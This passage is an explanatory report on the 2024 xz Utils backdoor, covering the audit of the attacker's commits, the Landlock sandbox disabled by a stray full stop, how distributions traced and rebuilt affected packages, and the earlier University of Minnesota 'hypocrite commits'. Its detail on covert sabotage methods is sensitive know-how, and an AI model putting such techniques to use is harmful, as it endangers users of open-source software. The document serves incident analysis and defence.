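Collin dates the first preparations to January 2024, a month before Jia Tan added the better-known files of 23 February. In January, Jia Tan added two test files for a new filter that rearranges programs for RISC-V processors so that they compress better. The files did test the filter, but Collin found that they were much larger than their genuine content required. Debian's decision to count the test release 5.5.1alpha as compromised may therefore have been less overcautious than it seemed.

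Before the second commit in the table, Collin had commented on the dictionary size, a compression setting, in the January files. He wrote in the notes that his comment gave Jia Tan "a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code".

### The full stop that disabled the sandbox

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up most of its own access to files. The xz command uses it as a sandbox, so a malicious file that takes control of xz during decompression can do less damage.

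People can build xz with either Autotools or CMake, and both have to find out whether the computer supports Landlock. Until February 2024 CMake only looked for a header file named linux/landlock.h. Some systems have this file but not the system calls that the sandbox needs, so the project had discussed a better test. On 26 February Jia Tan wrote one that compiles a short program using those calls. If the program compiles, CMake turns the sandbox on. If it does not, CMake assumes that the system lacks Landlock. The CMake version of the program contained these lines:

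```
#include <sys/prctl.h>
.
void my_sandbox(void)
{
```

The full stop on the second line is not valid C. The program could not compile on any computer, so CMake never enabled the sandbox.

A reader could easily miss the full stop. Git shows a plus sign in front of each new line in a change, so the line appeared as "+." instead of the "+" of an empty line. Everything around it was correct, and the commit fixed a real problem. The build did not fail either, because a test program that does not compile normally means that a feature is missing. Only someone who had explicitly told CMake to require Landlock would have seen an error. xz also compresses and decompresses files the same way without the sandbox.

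People commenting on GitHub noticed the full stop within hours of Freund's disclosure. Their comments disappeared when GitHub disabled the repository, but someone using the name sjw passed on the finding in a reply to Freund's message less than twelve hours after it was posted. About nine hours later, *CMake* (Collin, 2024), a one-line patch, replaced the full stop with an empty line. In another reply to Freund's message, Loganaden Velvindron traced the line to Jia Tan using a Git command that shows who last changed each line.

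The damage was probably small. sjw found the fault only in 5.6.1, could not reproduce it with Autotools, and knew of no distribution that built xz with CMake. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* places the typo in the configure script, which belongs to Autotools, but the change put it in the CMake file. Cox observes that the sandbox protects the xz command but not liblzma, so the sabotage did not help the attack on sshd. He thinks it was preparation for something else, though it is unclear what.

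The evidence that the full stop was sabotage is circumstantial. Collin found a similarly small error in Jia Tan's code for ARM64 processors, an odd typo in a name that made the build include a table it did not need, and he treated that one as a bug. Either could have been an honest typing error. But the full stop disabled a security feature, and Jia Tan wrote it three days after adding backdoor files to the same repository, so Collin's reading of it as sabotage is much more likely.

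He then looked for similar tricks elsewhere, checking sandbox code from December 2023 for misspelt names that would have had the same effect. He found none. He also wrote that a commit that supposedly changed only spacing had changed nothing else, with "no dots".

### Checks that other people can repeat

A bare "OK" asks readers to trust Collin's judgement. For some commits he supplied a command instead, so that anyone could check the result. One commit in July 2023 was supposed to move lines around without changing them, and a reader comparing a long block in two places could easily overlook one altered character. With the commit's identifier in place of COMMIT, the command is:

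```
git log -p COMMIT^! | sed 's/^-/+/' | grep ^+ | sort | uniq -u
```

It works in these steps:

1. Git prints the change, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one.
2. The sed command turns each leading minus into a plus, so a removed line and an identical added line now look the same.
3. The grep command keeps only these lines.
4. The last two commands sort them and print those that occur exactly once.

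If the commit only moved lines, each line occurs twice and disappears, leaving only labels such as file names in the output. Any altered line would also remain.

The command ignores the order of lines, which can matter in a program, and would also hide a new line that the author added twice. It is therefore a supplement to reading the change. Collin gave a similar command for a series of commits in September 2023 that replaced old-style quotation marks throughout the project. That version first converts the quotation marks in the removed lines so that any other difference stands out.

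Where Jia Tan had copied a file from another project, Collin could compare it with the original. He did this with a file from Gnulib, the GNU project's collection of shared code, and it matched.

Comparison was not enough to check the decoder. In February 2024, two large commits under Jia Tan's name added a faster way to decompress data. A decoder normally checks that it has not reached the end of its input before reading each byte. The new code checks once per round that at least 21 bytes are available, then reads without checking again. If a round needed more than 21 bytes, the decoder could read past the end of its input. That would be close to the kind of memory flaw Joey Hess feared Jia Tan had hidden.

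The limit is lower than 48, the maximum number of points in a round at which the decoder may read a byte. Collin explained that the decoder reads a byte only when it needs more data, which cannot happen at every point. He wrote that he had confirmed the limit mathematically and by experiment. Related code in XZ Embedded, a smaller version of the program, has used a similar limit of 20 since 2009 and has been in the Linux kernel since 2010.

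Jia Tan's original version had also used 20. Collin had raised the limit to 21 before committing the code, because this version could read one more byte at the end of the data. His later commit moved that last step into the fully checked code and returned the limit to 20. An off-by-one error in a memory check is a common honest mistake, but it would also make a good planted flaw. Collin presents it as a mistake, and nothing in the code could show whether it was deliberate.

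### Translations and release tarballs

Freund had found that part of the backdoor was only in the release tarballs, so reviewing the repository was not enough to show that the releases were safe. Besides 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, Jia Tan had made and signed the tarballs for five other releases, 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Collin checked those five and concluded that none contained anything malicious.

He compared each tarball with the repository. The files from the repository matched, except for the translations, which the packaging command updates, and the ChangeLog, which it generates from the commit history. He also checked the list of files in each archive and found no duplicate names. A tar archive can contain two files with the same name, and the later one normally replaces the earlier one during unpacking, so an attacker could show a reviewer one version and give the build another. The project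 had published each release in several compression formats, and the archive inside was the same in all of them.

Translators write text files, which a program called msgfmt compiles into binary files that xz can load quickly. Nobody can usefully read a binary file line by line, and Jia Tan had hidden the payload in binary files, so Collin recreated the compiled translations for 5.2.12, 5.4.6 and 5.6.1. He updated the text files in the repository with the standard tool and found that they differed from those in the tarballs only in a creation date. He then compiled them and got binary files identical to the ones Jia Tan had shipped. Getting the same result for the two older releases with a recent version of msgfmt requires one extra option. This is some of the strongest evidence in the notes, because it does not depend on anyone's memory or opinion of Jia Tan.

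The text files differed in places from those held by the Translation Project, the volunteer group that produces them. Most of the differences were spacing changes to fix alignment or long lines, which the maintainers had usually discussed with the translators.

The PDF versions of the manual were harder to check. Each contains its creation time and depends on the version of the software that made it, so Collin could not recreate them exactly. He found that they looked normal and differed in size by only a few bytes. The project left them out of its tarballs from 5.6.2 onward, according to the release notes in Red Hat Bugzilla's *xz-5.6.2 is available* (2024).

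Two releases had oddities that could have looked like tampering.

In version 5.4.4, one of the four signatures was noticeably later than the others. Jia Tan had compressed that copy of the archive at a low setting, Collin pointed out that the file was too big, and Jia Tan uploaded a smaller one with a new signature before announcing the release. The two newest entries in the ChangeLog also have commit identifiers that do not match the tagged release. Jia Tan had made the last two commits in one copy of the repository and then re-created them as patches in another, which gave them new identifiers although the content was the same. The tag came from the first copy and the public branch from the second. Collin and Jia Tan decided to replace the tag, so its signature is later than those on the tarballs. Collin did not think it worth asking Jia Tan to remake the tarballs.

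Before the official release of version 5.4.5, Collin noticed that the archive recorded the wrong owners and permissions for its files, and he asked about it. The simplest explanation was that Jia Tan had packaged it with the standard command, `make dist`, instead of the project's own `make mydist`, which resets these details. Jia Tan would not admit to such a simple error, though Collin observed that doing so would have been the easiest way to end the questions. Collin compared the archive with one he had made himself, found nothing else wrong, and let the release go ahead.

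Debian returned to this version in March 2024, so his comparison is useful evidence that the tarball was clean. The same comparison would probably have exposed the altered build file in 5.6.0 if both maintainers used the same versions of the build tools.

### Time zones and the security policy

While Collin was working, other people searched the commits for clues about Jia Tan's identity. Git records the author's time zone with each commit. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) found 690 commits with Jia Tan as author. Of these, 676 were recorded at UTC+8, the offset used in China, and the other 14 at UTC+2 or UTC+3. Colomar suggested that Jia Tan had made these 14 while visiting an intelligence agency, and wrote that reviewers should give them special attention. Four of the 14 are duplicates, because his search covered all branches, so there are only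 ten distinct changes.

The same day, Hess (2024) answered that many of these commits listed Collin as the committer and looked like patches he had applied from emails. Collin's own commits are two hours ahead in winter and three in summer. Vegard Nossum attributed the pattern to "normal boring maintainer edits" and advised people to wait for Collin's account.

Colomar had also found four commits that Jia Tan appeared to have committed from the unusual time zone. He discovered his mistake using a script that Jacob Bachmeyer gave him for studying the dates. In a message that Bachmeyer (2024) quoted on 12 April, Colomar explained that Jia Tan had apparently rebased some of Collin's commits (reapplied them on top of newer work) with an option that copies the author's date. He called the theory "a red herring" and concluded that all of Jia Tan's own actions were eight hours ahead of UTC. Even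 so, the time zone is weak evidence of where Jia Tan was, since anyone can set a computer to any time zone.

Collin's notes give a similar explanation. He had sometimes committed work in Jia Tan's name by agreement, including the two large decoder commits, and one of his usual Git commands resets the author's date. Reviewers who followed the theory would have examined the wrong commits, because the 14 included neither the Landlock sabotage nor any of the eight backdoor commits.

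Some people also speculated about a commit that shortened the project's security policy, the page that tells people how to report a vulnerability. Someone hiding a backdoor might want fewer or vaguer reports. Collin wrote that he had already asked Jia Tan to simplify the project's other forms, and that people who find such bugs do not need detailed instructions. The two had disagreed about how long reporters should wait before going public, with Collin favoring 21 to 30 days and Jia Tan wanting to keep 90. A longer delay would have helped an attacker, but Jia Tan was only defending the period already in the policy.

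### Keeping the history and removing ifunc

Collin's commit of 9 April removed the malicious files from the current code but left them in the repository's history. The developers discussed rebasing the master branch to remove the eight commits from it, but decided against it. According to *XZ Utils backdoor*, the main benefit of rebasing would have been to stop antivirus programs from flagging the files.

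Rewriting the history to drop a commit from January 2024 would have changed the identifier of every later commit on the branch, because Git calculates each identifier partly from the commits before it. Links in Freund's message and other analyses would no longer have matched the official history, and everyone with a copy of the repository would have had to reconcile it with the new version. A rewrite would also have made it harder to show that nobody had quietly changed anything else. Without one, Collin could report that he had seen no forced replacement of the main branches since their official move to GitHub.

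The 5.6.2 release went further than the eight commits by also dropping ifunc, the start-up mechanism that the backdoor had relied on. Collin wrote in both the commit message and the release notes that this was "NOT done for security reasons". In xz, ifunc could speed up only programs that use the library's checksum functions directly, and he did not think this benefit justified the extra code.

Others did make a security argument. In April 2024, Zack Weinberg proposed that glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, replace ifunc with a simple table of alternatives. No application code would then have to run so early, which would close the route the backdoor had used. James (2024), in *Maybe we should get rid of ifuncs*, agreed that ifunc was very difficult to use safely even without malice. His example appears to be the bug that made xz 5.6.0 crash on Gentoo.

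Removing ifunc also made part of the audit unnecessary. The notes leave open whether Hans Jansen submitted his patches in good faith, because these commits no longer matter now that the code is gone. A project can easily remove a feature that brings little benefit, but not something like the decoder.

Collin treated test data similarly. He removed two tests from 2009, long before Jia Tan arrived, because their binary input files were hard to reproduce. He added a program that generates the data for the ARM64 tests. He also changed the CMake build so that people can delete the tests directory before building xz, which ensures that nothing in it can influence the result. This change would not have stopped the backdoor, because it came in through Autotools.

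### A reviewer who had approved the work

Collin was reviewing the work of someone he had collaborated with for two years, and he had approved much of it himself, so he could explain changes that nobody else could. He knew that he had requested the decoder changes, that the two maintainers had argued for months over how to arrange the checksum code, and that one faulty commit reached the master branch because his objection in a chat arrived slightly too late. But many of these explanations come from private conversations, so other people have to take his word for them.

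Collin's involvement also made some flaws harder for him to see, most clearly in the Landlock commit. Cox notes in his timeline that Git lists Collin as the committer, and considers it more likely that Collin missed the full stop than that someone forged his name. Collin confirms in his notes that the project had discussed the need for the change. He therefore probably committed the sabotaged change himself in February without noticing the problem, and strangers on GitHub found it in March. He also admits in the notes that he accepted several changes against his own judgement because Jia Tan kept asking.

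A second reading by the same person had some value, because he now knew that the author was hostile, and he was looking for tricks. But he was likely to make the same assumptions about how the code worked and what each part was for, so he could again miss a hidden flaw that depended on one of them.

Other people checked parts of the work, and James contributed the most. He ran CodeQL and Coverity, two programs that search source code for likely errors, and arranged for the project's automated tests to run under Valgrind and on three more operating systems. CodeQL found two header files without the usual protection against being included twice, and Coverity produced a warning that Collin silenced because the value could not go out of range. These tools mainly find accidental mistakes. Collin also fixed several small bugs during the review, including one he noticed while reading a test Jia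 Tan had written.

In the first days, Salvatore Bonaccorso at Debian began reading commits, but only those between 5.4.2 and 5.4.5. When Kekäläinen later examined Debian's source packages, he left out the compiled programs because they are so hard to audit, and he assumed that Debian's build machines were trustworthy. None of these efforts included a second reading of all the commits in Collin's notes, and the patches Collin had merged in 2022 received even less attention.

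## Tracing what the bad releases had touched

Replacing the bad package did not undo anything it might already have done to a computer. On 29 March 2024 Russ Allbery, a Debian developer, asked what exactly the backdoor did. If it targeted only sshd, the number of affected systems was limited. But many other programs load liblzma, including apt-get, which installs Debian's packages, and many Debian developers ran unstable or testing on their own machines. If the code also stole keys, Allbery wrote, there would be a lot more to clean up.

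Distributions also use xz to build other software. openSUSE, another large distribution, compresses its own packages with a different tool, but it used xz to unpack the source code of GCC, the compiler that builds everything else it ships. *What we need to take away from the XZ Backdoor* (Mueller, 2024) explains that openSUSE checked the signature on the source archive before unpacking it but did not check the extracted files. In the worst case, the bad xz could have altered those files, and the resulting compiler could have put malicious code into any program built with it.

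Distributors had to find out who had installed the bad package, what they themselves had built while it was present, and where copies of it survived.

### Who had installed it

A distribution's exposure window is the period in which it offered the bad package. Almost all of these windows closed between 28 and 30 March 2024, but they opened at different times.

| Distribution | Exposure window in 2024 |
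|---|---|
| Debian unstable | 26 February to 28 March |
| Debian testing | 5 to 29 March |
| Progress Linux, optional newer packages | 26 February to 30 March |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | 7 to 28 March |
| Fedora 40 pre-release, test updates | Roughly the first week of March |
| Fedora Rawhide (the development version) | Until 29 March |

Few Ubuntu users were exposed. According to Ubuntu's *Xz/liblzma security update*, version 5.6.0 reached only the "proposed" area of the coming 24.04 release, where new packages wait for approval, and was never in the daily test images. Only people who had enabled that area or installed the library by hand could have had it.

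Fedora had more trouble working out who was affected. Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094*, an alert published on 29 March, had been corrected three times by 4 April. It first told Fedora 40 beta users that they might have the package if they had opted into test updates, but readers pointed out that Fedora turns these updates on by default in a pre-release. Users also couldn't tell from the version number alone whether the backdoor was active. Fedora's third build of 5.6.0 came from the bad tarball, but the packager had turned off ifunc, which accidentally disabled the backdoor. Users had to look up the exact build in their package manager's history.

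The advice to people who had installed the package also varied. *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library* (Meissner, 2024) recommended reinstalling any machine whose SSH service was open to the internet and replacing any passwords and keys an intruder could have taken from it. Nobody knew whether anyone had used the backdoor, and examining the machine would probably not reveal a break-in. Other users only had to update and restart. Fedora Magazine later recommended that everyone who had received the bad update, or thought they might have, do a full reinstallation.

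The administrators of cfarm, a pool of machines that free-software developers share, did less. Jonglez (2024), in *CVE-2024-3094 (compromised xz-utils / liblzma)*, reported that they had found the bad package on one machine, updated it and rebooted. A reboot clears the old library from memory but would not remove anything an intruder had left on the disk.

### What distributors had built with it

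SUSE, the company that sponsors openSUSE, had received a hint about xz a few days before the public disclosure. Its staff began listing the packages that openSUSE had built with the suspect compiler, a list Mueller calls very large. They expected to need another couple of hours to understand the payload and decided not to wait. They threw away every package built with the suspect xz or compiler and rebuilt them all using only packages from a safe backup. openSUSE regularly practises rebuilding itself this way, so the job took a lot of computing but little human work, and the updates were out before Freund's message appeared.

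Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, also rebuilt packages. Few users had received the bad library, but Canonical's build machines could have used it while making other packages. Zemczak (2024), in *Noble Numbat Beta milestone delayed (xz/liblzma security update)*, announced on 3 April that Canonical was deleting every binary package made for 24.04 since 26 February and rebuilding them all in new build environments. This delayed the beta from 4 to 11 April. The announcement does not give the number of packages. For xz itself, Langasek (2024), in *[ubuntu/noble-proposed] xz-utils 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1build1 (Accepted)*, recorded a "no-change rebuild" on 31 March, which used the same source with a slightly higher version number so that the new build would replace the old one.

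NixOS had the largest rebuild for which anyone gave a figure, although the backdoor posed little risk to it. Its unstable version shipped 5.6.1, but NixOS does not build the Debian or Red Hat style packages that the malicious script looked for. The security team still went back to 5.4.6. NixOS ties each package to exact copies of the software it was built with, and xz is part of the basic toolset for all of them. On the project's forum, contributors estimated that the change queued 220,000 packages across four platforms and would take about ten days. The first attempt failed because GitHub had disabled the xz repository, according to NixOS's *CVE-2024-3094*. The maintainers had also sent the change by a slow route to avoid holding up everyone else's work, which was reasonable because the backdoor had never been active in their builds.

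Progress Linux, a small distribution based on Debian, went furthest. Both its Git server and its main package server had been running affected versions of xz. Progress Linux's *A backdoor in xz-utils (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024) reports that an audit of every repository and package found no sign of tampering. But one of the servers had held a key for signing packages. The key was protected by a passphrase, but the project decided to treat all its data and systems as compromised anyway. Its log shows these steps:

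1. On 30 March it locked down all its systems, stopped processing packages and carried out the audit.
2. On 31 March it set up a new computer with no network connection (an "air-gapped" machine) and began wiping the first server.
3. On 1 April it generated new signing and login keys on the air-gapped machine, and wiped a build server.
4. By 7 April it had a new build server and temporary servers for Git and packages.
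5. On 8 April it finished rebuilding its stable repository.

The remaining work included packages for other processor types, two older releases, and getting the new keys into Debian. The project was also looking for a sponsor to pay for two hardware devices for storing its signing keys.

Sourceware, which hosts the development of GCC and other basic programming tools, had much less work to do. Wielaard (2024) wrote in *Security warning about xz library compromise* on 29 March that Sourceware had reset three containers, isolated environments for testing builds on Debian testing, Fedora Rawhide and openSUSE Tumbleweed. The containers had no SSH installed and ran on separate machines from the main servers and backups. Sourceware later said it had been able to "just zap the affected systems", but admitted that already having them set up that way was partly luck.

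| Response | Reported cost | What it could put right |
|---|---|---|
| cfarm: update and reboot | One machine | The bad library, but no damage already done |
| Sourceware: reset containers | Three containers | Anything in the containers, provided nothing had escaped from them |
| openSUSE: rebuild from a safe backup | A few hours of heavy computing | Packages altered by the bad xz or a compiler built with it |
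| Ubuntu: rebuild in new environments | One week's delay to the beta | Altered packages and tampered build environments, from 26 February onward |
| Progress Linux: wipe, replace keys and rebuild | Nine days to restore the stable repository, with more to do | Altered packages, tampered servers and stolen keys |

The table omits NixOS because it did not suspect its packages and rebuilt them as a consequence of changing xz versions. Fedora Magazine's two notices describe withdrawing the package and advising users, but neither mentions a mass rebuild. The first notice also explains that the problem could have been much larger, because Fedora 40 was about to become the starting point for CentOS Stream 10 and, through it, the next Red Hat Enterprise Linux. If Freund had found the backdoor two or three months later, those systems and several built from them, including Amazon's and Oracle's, would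 have needed the same treatment.

With hindsight, the rebuilds probably replaced sound packages. A later analysis by the security firm Binarly, summarised in its *Persistent Risk* (2025), found that the malicious code was designed to replace three functions inside a running sshd, so it would have done nothing in a program that was only unpacking a compiler's source. But openSUSE and Canonical could not rely on this when they made their decisions, and someone with the attacker's key could still have logged in to a build server through its own sshd and altered packages by hand. Progress Linux had been running affected servers, so it had more reason than most to start again.

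As late as December 2025, William Richards wrote to a Debian list to ask whether developers had compressed software with the bad release. Someone replied by asking whether there was any reason to think the exploit had targeted anything else. The published analysis suggests there was not. Anyone who still has an original file can check its compressed copy by unpacking it with a clean version of xz and comparing the result with the original.

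### Debian's reproducible-builds check

Debian's stable release had never included the bad xz, but malicious code could still have reached it through Debian's build machines. These machines also built packages for unstable, in environments that may have contained the bad version. Bastian Blank, a Debian developer, complained that these builds ran with full administrative rights and too little separation from the host. "We don't even know if the buildd hosts are untampered", he wrote. A compromised host could have altered a security update for stable that was unrelated to xz.

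Philipp Kern asked whether reproducible builds could test this, and Vagrant Cascadian tried it that night. The tester installs the same versions of the compiler and other tools that Debian used, rebuilds the package on a different machine, and compares the result with the file Debian published.

Cascadian (2024) posted the results in *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates* at 02:38 UTC on 30 March, less than a day after Freund's message. Eleven recent security updates for Debian stable matched bit for bit when rebuilt, including Samba, which shares files over a network, and Squid, a web proxy. The replacement xz-utils package in unstable also matched. A build of Open vSwitch was still running. Cascadian had not yet tried Chromium, Firefox or Thunderbird, which take a lot of time and disk space to build, and had not tested any updates for the older stable release.

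For each of the eleven packages, a match is strong evidence that Debian's build machine did not add anything, because the second machine would have had to make exactly the same alteration to match a tampered build. The matches are much weaker evidence about packages that Cascadian did not test. If a compromised host had altered one update in ten at random, the chance that all eleven tested updates would be clean is 0.9 to the power of 11, or about 31%. If it had altered one in four, the chance falls to about 4%. The check therefore makes widespread tampering unlikely but could easily have missed a few altered packages. A real attacker would not have chosen at random either, and might well have preferred a web browser to most of the packages on Cascadian's list.

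A match does not rule out malicious source code, so the backdoored xz packages could have passed this test. It also does not rule out a tampered compiler or unpacking tool if the tester installs the tampered version to reproduce the original conditions.

This was a practical problem for the xz-utils package. Building xz requires an existing copy of xz, and Cascadian had to find the right set of old packages in Debian's archive of past versions to get a match. That set included xz 5.6.0, so Cascadian may have used a backdoored tool to check the package that replaced it. Cascadian also acknowledged that the test machine had built software with packages from unstable in the previous two months and might have run the bad xz. A stronger test would build the package with tools from before the exposure window on a machine that had never run unstable. However, a mismatch would then be harder to interpret,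 because different compiler versions often produce different output from the same source.

Later on 30 March, Bonaccorso, of Debian's security team, asked Cascadian "as extra paranoia" to do the same check on a postponed update to util-linux, a set of basic system commands. Bonaccorso had supplied the finished packages but not the source, which Cascadian needed to start, so he added the missing files that evening.

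Cascadian's check took one volunteer an evening and left every package in place. openSUSE and Ubuntu used far more computing power, but they replaced all the packages, so they did not need to know whether any particular one was sound. Debian could use Cascadian's method only because volunteers had spent years making its packages reproducible. The method was also easier to use on stable, whose build tools hardly change, than on unstable.

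### The delayed point release and the tracker

Debian had planned to publish version 12.6, a collection of fixes for its stable release, on 6 April 2024. On 29 March, Adam Barratt of the release team announced that it was postponed "due to recent events". Donald Norwood explained on Debian's news feed that the project was investigating the backdoor's effects on its archive. According to Debian (2024), version 12.6 came out on 29 June, twelve weeks late.

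The investigation seems to have held up 12.6 for a week or two, but most of that delay had little to do with xz. In early April Jonathan Wiltshire, also of the release team, wrote that they were in a good position to freeze the contents that weekend and publish on 13 April, if enough people were available. Later in the month Wiltshire still hoped for 27 April, but nobody from the archive or press teams had confirmed. If they missed that date, Wiltshire expected they might wait and publish alongside the final update to the previous release.

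Debian coordinated the rest of the clean-up through a public tracker, Debian's *Xz 2024 Incident*, where each team had a label for its own tasks. More than a year later, six of the twelve issues in Debian's list were closed and six were open:

- replacing the virtual machines for piuparts, a tool that tests whether packages install and uninstall properly
- withdrawing cloud images, which are ready-made disks for starting rented virtual machines
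- withdrawing the cloud images on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service
- removing packages from snapshot.debian.org, the archive of past versions
- holding a debriefing in person
- considering a further downgrade of xz

Outsiders cannot tell from the tracker whether anyone replaced the test machines. This matters because those machines routinely install packages from unstable. The open issue does not prove that the work remained undone, since nobody had closed it even after Debian moved to the clean 5.6.2 in June 2024, which made the further downgrade irrelevant.

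One of the tasks was to remove the bad packages from the archive of past versions. This would protect anyone who might install them by mistake, but there was good reason to hesitate because it would also make some builds impossible to repeat exactly. Cascadian had needed that archive, including its copy of 5.6.0, to check the replacement package.

### Copies that survived

Updating a package does not change copies already made of the old version. Ubuntu warned anyone who ran a private mirror of its packages to search it for version 5.6.0. Copies of a library included inside other programs are harder to find because they do not appear in a list of installed packages. CPython included such a copy, so its security team had to check its releases directly, as *CPython, PyPI, and many Python packages are not affected by the backdoor* reports.

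System images can spread a bad release furthest, because a single image can start any number of new machines with that release installed. Arch Linux's *The xz package has been backdoored* listed an installation disc from 1 March 2024, two virtual machine images and some container images as affected. Arch later added that users could mostly ignore the notice, because its own builds had not activated the backdoor.

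Debian's cloud images were a more serious problem. On 30 March, Vandegrift (2024) asked in *Bug#1068107* for someone to withdraw all daily images of unstable since 27 February and those of testing from 5 to 28 March. Vandegrift lacked the access to remove any of these images, and did not yet know why the newest unstable ones still listed version 5.6.0. Blank replied with a link to the tracker, where the request became one of the six issues that stayed open.

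The backdoor lasted longest in container images. An image contains a program and the parts of an operating system it needs, and developers usually make one by adding their software to a ready-made base image. Docker Hub, the largest public collection, keeps old images unless someone deletes them. In August 2025 Binarly reported that 12 of Debian's images there still contained the backdoor. Ten had labels dated 11 March 2024, and two had no label.

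Binarly then looked for images that other people had built on top of these. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories and no index of which images use a given base, so the researchers compiled a list of likely ones by hand and from web searches. They found 24 affected entries and did not look for images built on those. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, reported 35 further images in *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub*, but Binarly's "more than 35" includes Debian's own. Either number is a minimum. The search covered only images based on Debian, which keeps its old images on Docker Hub, so the situation for Fedora and openSUSE was unknown.

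Four of the 24 images were the latest version in their repository, so someone who asked for the newest image would have received the backdoor 17 months after its discovery. At least two of the images, "jenkins-builder" and "github-runner", had names that suggest they were for building software, and "jenkins-builder" was also one of the four. If people used these images that way, the bad xz was still present while they built new programs.

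On 6 August 2025, Haruyama asked Debian on Binarly's behalf to remove the ten labelled images (*Bug#1110476*, 2025). A member of Debian's cloud team closed the request within 15 minutes because a different group maintains the container images. That group decided to keep them. In comments quoted by It's FOSS, Tianon Gravi, one of the group's maintainers, cited the "wafer thin vectors of attack", the age of the images, and the fact that they came from development versions that nobody should have used in production even when they were new. According to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*, Debian would leave them up as "historical artifacts".

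Binarly agreed that people should use current images and that the practical danger was limited. An attacker would need the secret key and network access to a container running an SSH server, which most containers do not run. But Binarly thought it wrong to leave images publicly available when they contained a backdoor that might be reachable over a network. Gravi's reasons are convincing for Debian's own images, whose labels show their age, but less so for images that other people built on them, such as "controlplane/sectools", which was labelled simply "latest". Users of that image could not tell from its name that it contained a development version of Debian from March 2024. Deleting Debian's images would not have fixed the ones already built on them, but it would have stopped anyone from building more.

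As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Binarly's scan or a report that the images are gone, so it is unclear how many are still available.

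## The contributor's patches to other projects, and the kernel's earlier mass re-review

Collin's review covered only xz, but Jia Tan had also worked on other projects, whose developers had to check those contributions themselves. People looked first at libarchive, Google's OSS-Fuzz testing service, and a set of patches proposed for the Linux kernel.

### libarchive, OSS-Fuzz and the pending kernel patches

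libarchive is a library that reads and writes archive files, and it includes its own version of the tar command. In 2021 Jia Tan changed how that command reports errors while unpacking an archive. The old code printed the messages with a function called safe_fprintf, which filters out control characters. Jia Tan replaced it with plain fprintf, which does not. A terminal obeys control characters, for example by moving the cursor or erasing text, so a carefully made archive might have been able to alter what the user saw on the screen. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, raised the change on 30 March 2024 in the discussion that followed Freund's message. He thought it "pretty minor" but "a bit suspicious" now that people knew Jia Tan hid backdoors.

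By then libarchive had already fixed the code. The fix is dated about six hours after Freund's message, and the distribution Guix copied it into its collection as *libarchive remove potential backdoor.patch* (Maste, 2024). Maste gave it a much milder title, about making error reporting more robust and using the correct error number, so Jia Tan's version seems to have contained an ordinary bug as well. Guix noted that libarchive was reviewing all of Jia Tan's contributions, but it is unclear whether that review found anything else.

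Nobody established whether Jia Tan had weakened the error messages on purpose. The change came more than two years before the backdoor, so it could have been a test of how closely reviewers read, or a careless mistake. The libarchive maintainers did not need to know which, because filtering the messages was better in either case and the repair took only a few lines.

Jia Tan's two changes at OSS-Fuzz, which redirected bug reports and turned off ifunc in the test builds, were harder to assess because they altered settings rather than code. A reviewer can read both in a minute but cannot tell from them which errors the tests would otherwise have reported, or what Jia Tan did with the reports that arrived. To find out, someone would have to rerun the tests on the old versions with ifunc turned on and go through a year of bug reports.

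*Timeline of the xz open source attack* records no reversal of the ifunc setting. The tests would probably have missed the backdoor anyway, since it was active only in Debian- and Red Hat-style package builds. The setting also became unnecessary in May 2024, when Collin removed ifunc from xz.

Collin himself sent the kernel patches on 20 March 2024, nine days before the disclosure. The series would have listed both him and Jia Tan as maintainers of the kernel's xz code, instead of his address alone. Ivan Delalande had wanted people to scrutinise this series. Cox saw no sign that Collin had meant harm, but thought that Jia Tan might have prompted the change and that a recognised role in the kernel would have been useful for later attacks. The series was still pending, so developers could hold it back without reverting anything.

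### The University of Minnesota patches

The kernel's developers had checked a much larger body of distrusted work three years earlier. From 2018, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent them roughly 400 bug fixes, mostly connected with papers the researchers were writing about finding bugs automatically. In August 2020, two of the researchers sent deliberately flawed patches, which they called "hypocrite commits", to test whether reviewers would notice the flaws. They used the invented names George Acosta and James Bond.

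The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten kernel developers, later reconstructed what had happened. Its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) attributes five patches to the two false names. The researchers said one was a genuine fix, sent under a false name because they had already set up the computer for the experiment. Reviewers rejected three of the other four. The one they accepted turned out to be correct, because its author had misunderstood how the kernel handles PCI devices and had failed to create the intended flaw.

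The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) also describes one of the four as valid, but reports that all four were stopped before they got past review. The board's record of the accepted commit is more convincing because it gives the commit's identifier in the kernel repository. Developers later removed that commit because the kernel does not accept work under a false name.

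The researchers published their paper in November 2020. When a member of the group sent more poor-quality patches on 6 April 2021, many kernel developers suspected another experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman responded on 21 April with *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* (2021), a series of 190 patches, each meant to revert one commit from a university address. Another 68 commits needed manual review. Some of those could not be reverted because other developers had already undone or repaired them, which he took as proof that the university's submissions were "almost universally wrong".

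Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* reported that the researchers disagreed, maintaining in an open letter that all 190 patches had been correct as far as they could tell.

The board published its results on 5 May, two weeks after the proposed reverts:

| Result of the re-review | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 349 | 80.2% |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 | 9.0% |
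| Incorrect, but already fixed or reverted | 25 | 5.7% |
| No longer relevant, because the code was gone | 12 | 2.8% |
| Older than the research group | 9 | 2.1% |
| Incorrect, removed at the author's request | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 435 | 100% |

The board did not count commits that nobody could revert cleanly. Kroah-Hartman had said that his 68 included some of these, but not how many. Most of them probably belong in the third row.

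These figures are inconsistent with both sides' first statements. Four in five commits were sound, but about one in seven had been faulty at some point. The 39 include the Acosta patch, which the board itself called valid, so only 38 were wrong. None of the 435 commits is known to have contained a planted flaw. In the thread about the reverts, Jason Gunthorpe (2021) thought the errors were "as expected" from people who run automated analysis tools, because they often lack the knowledge to write a good fix and can rarely test it.

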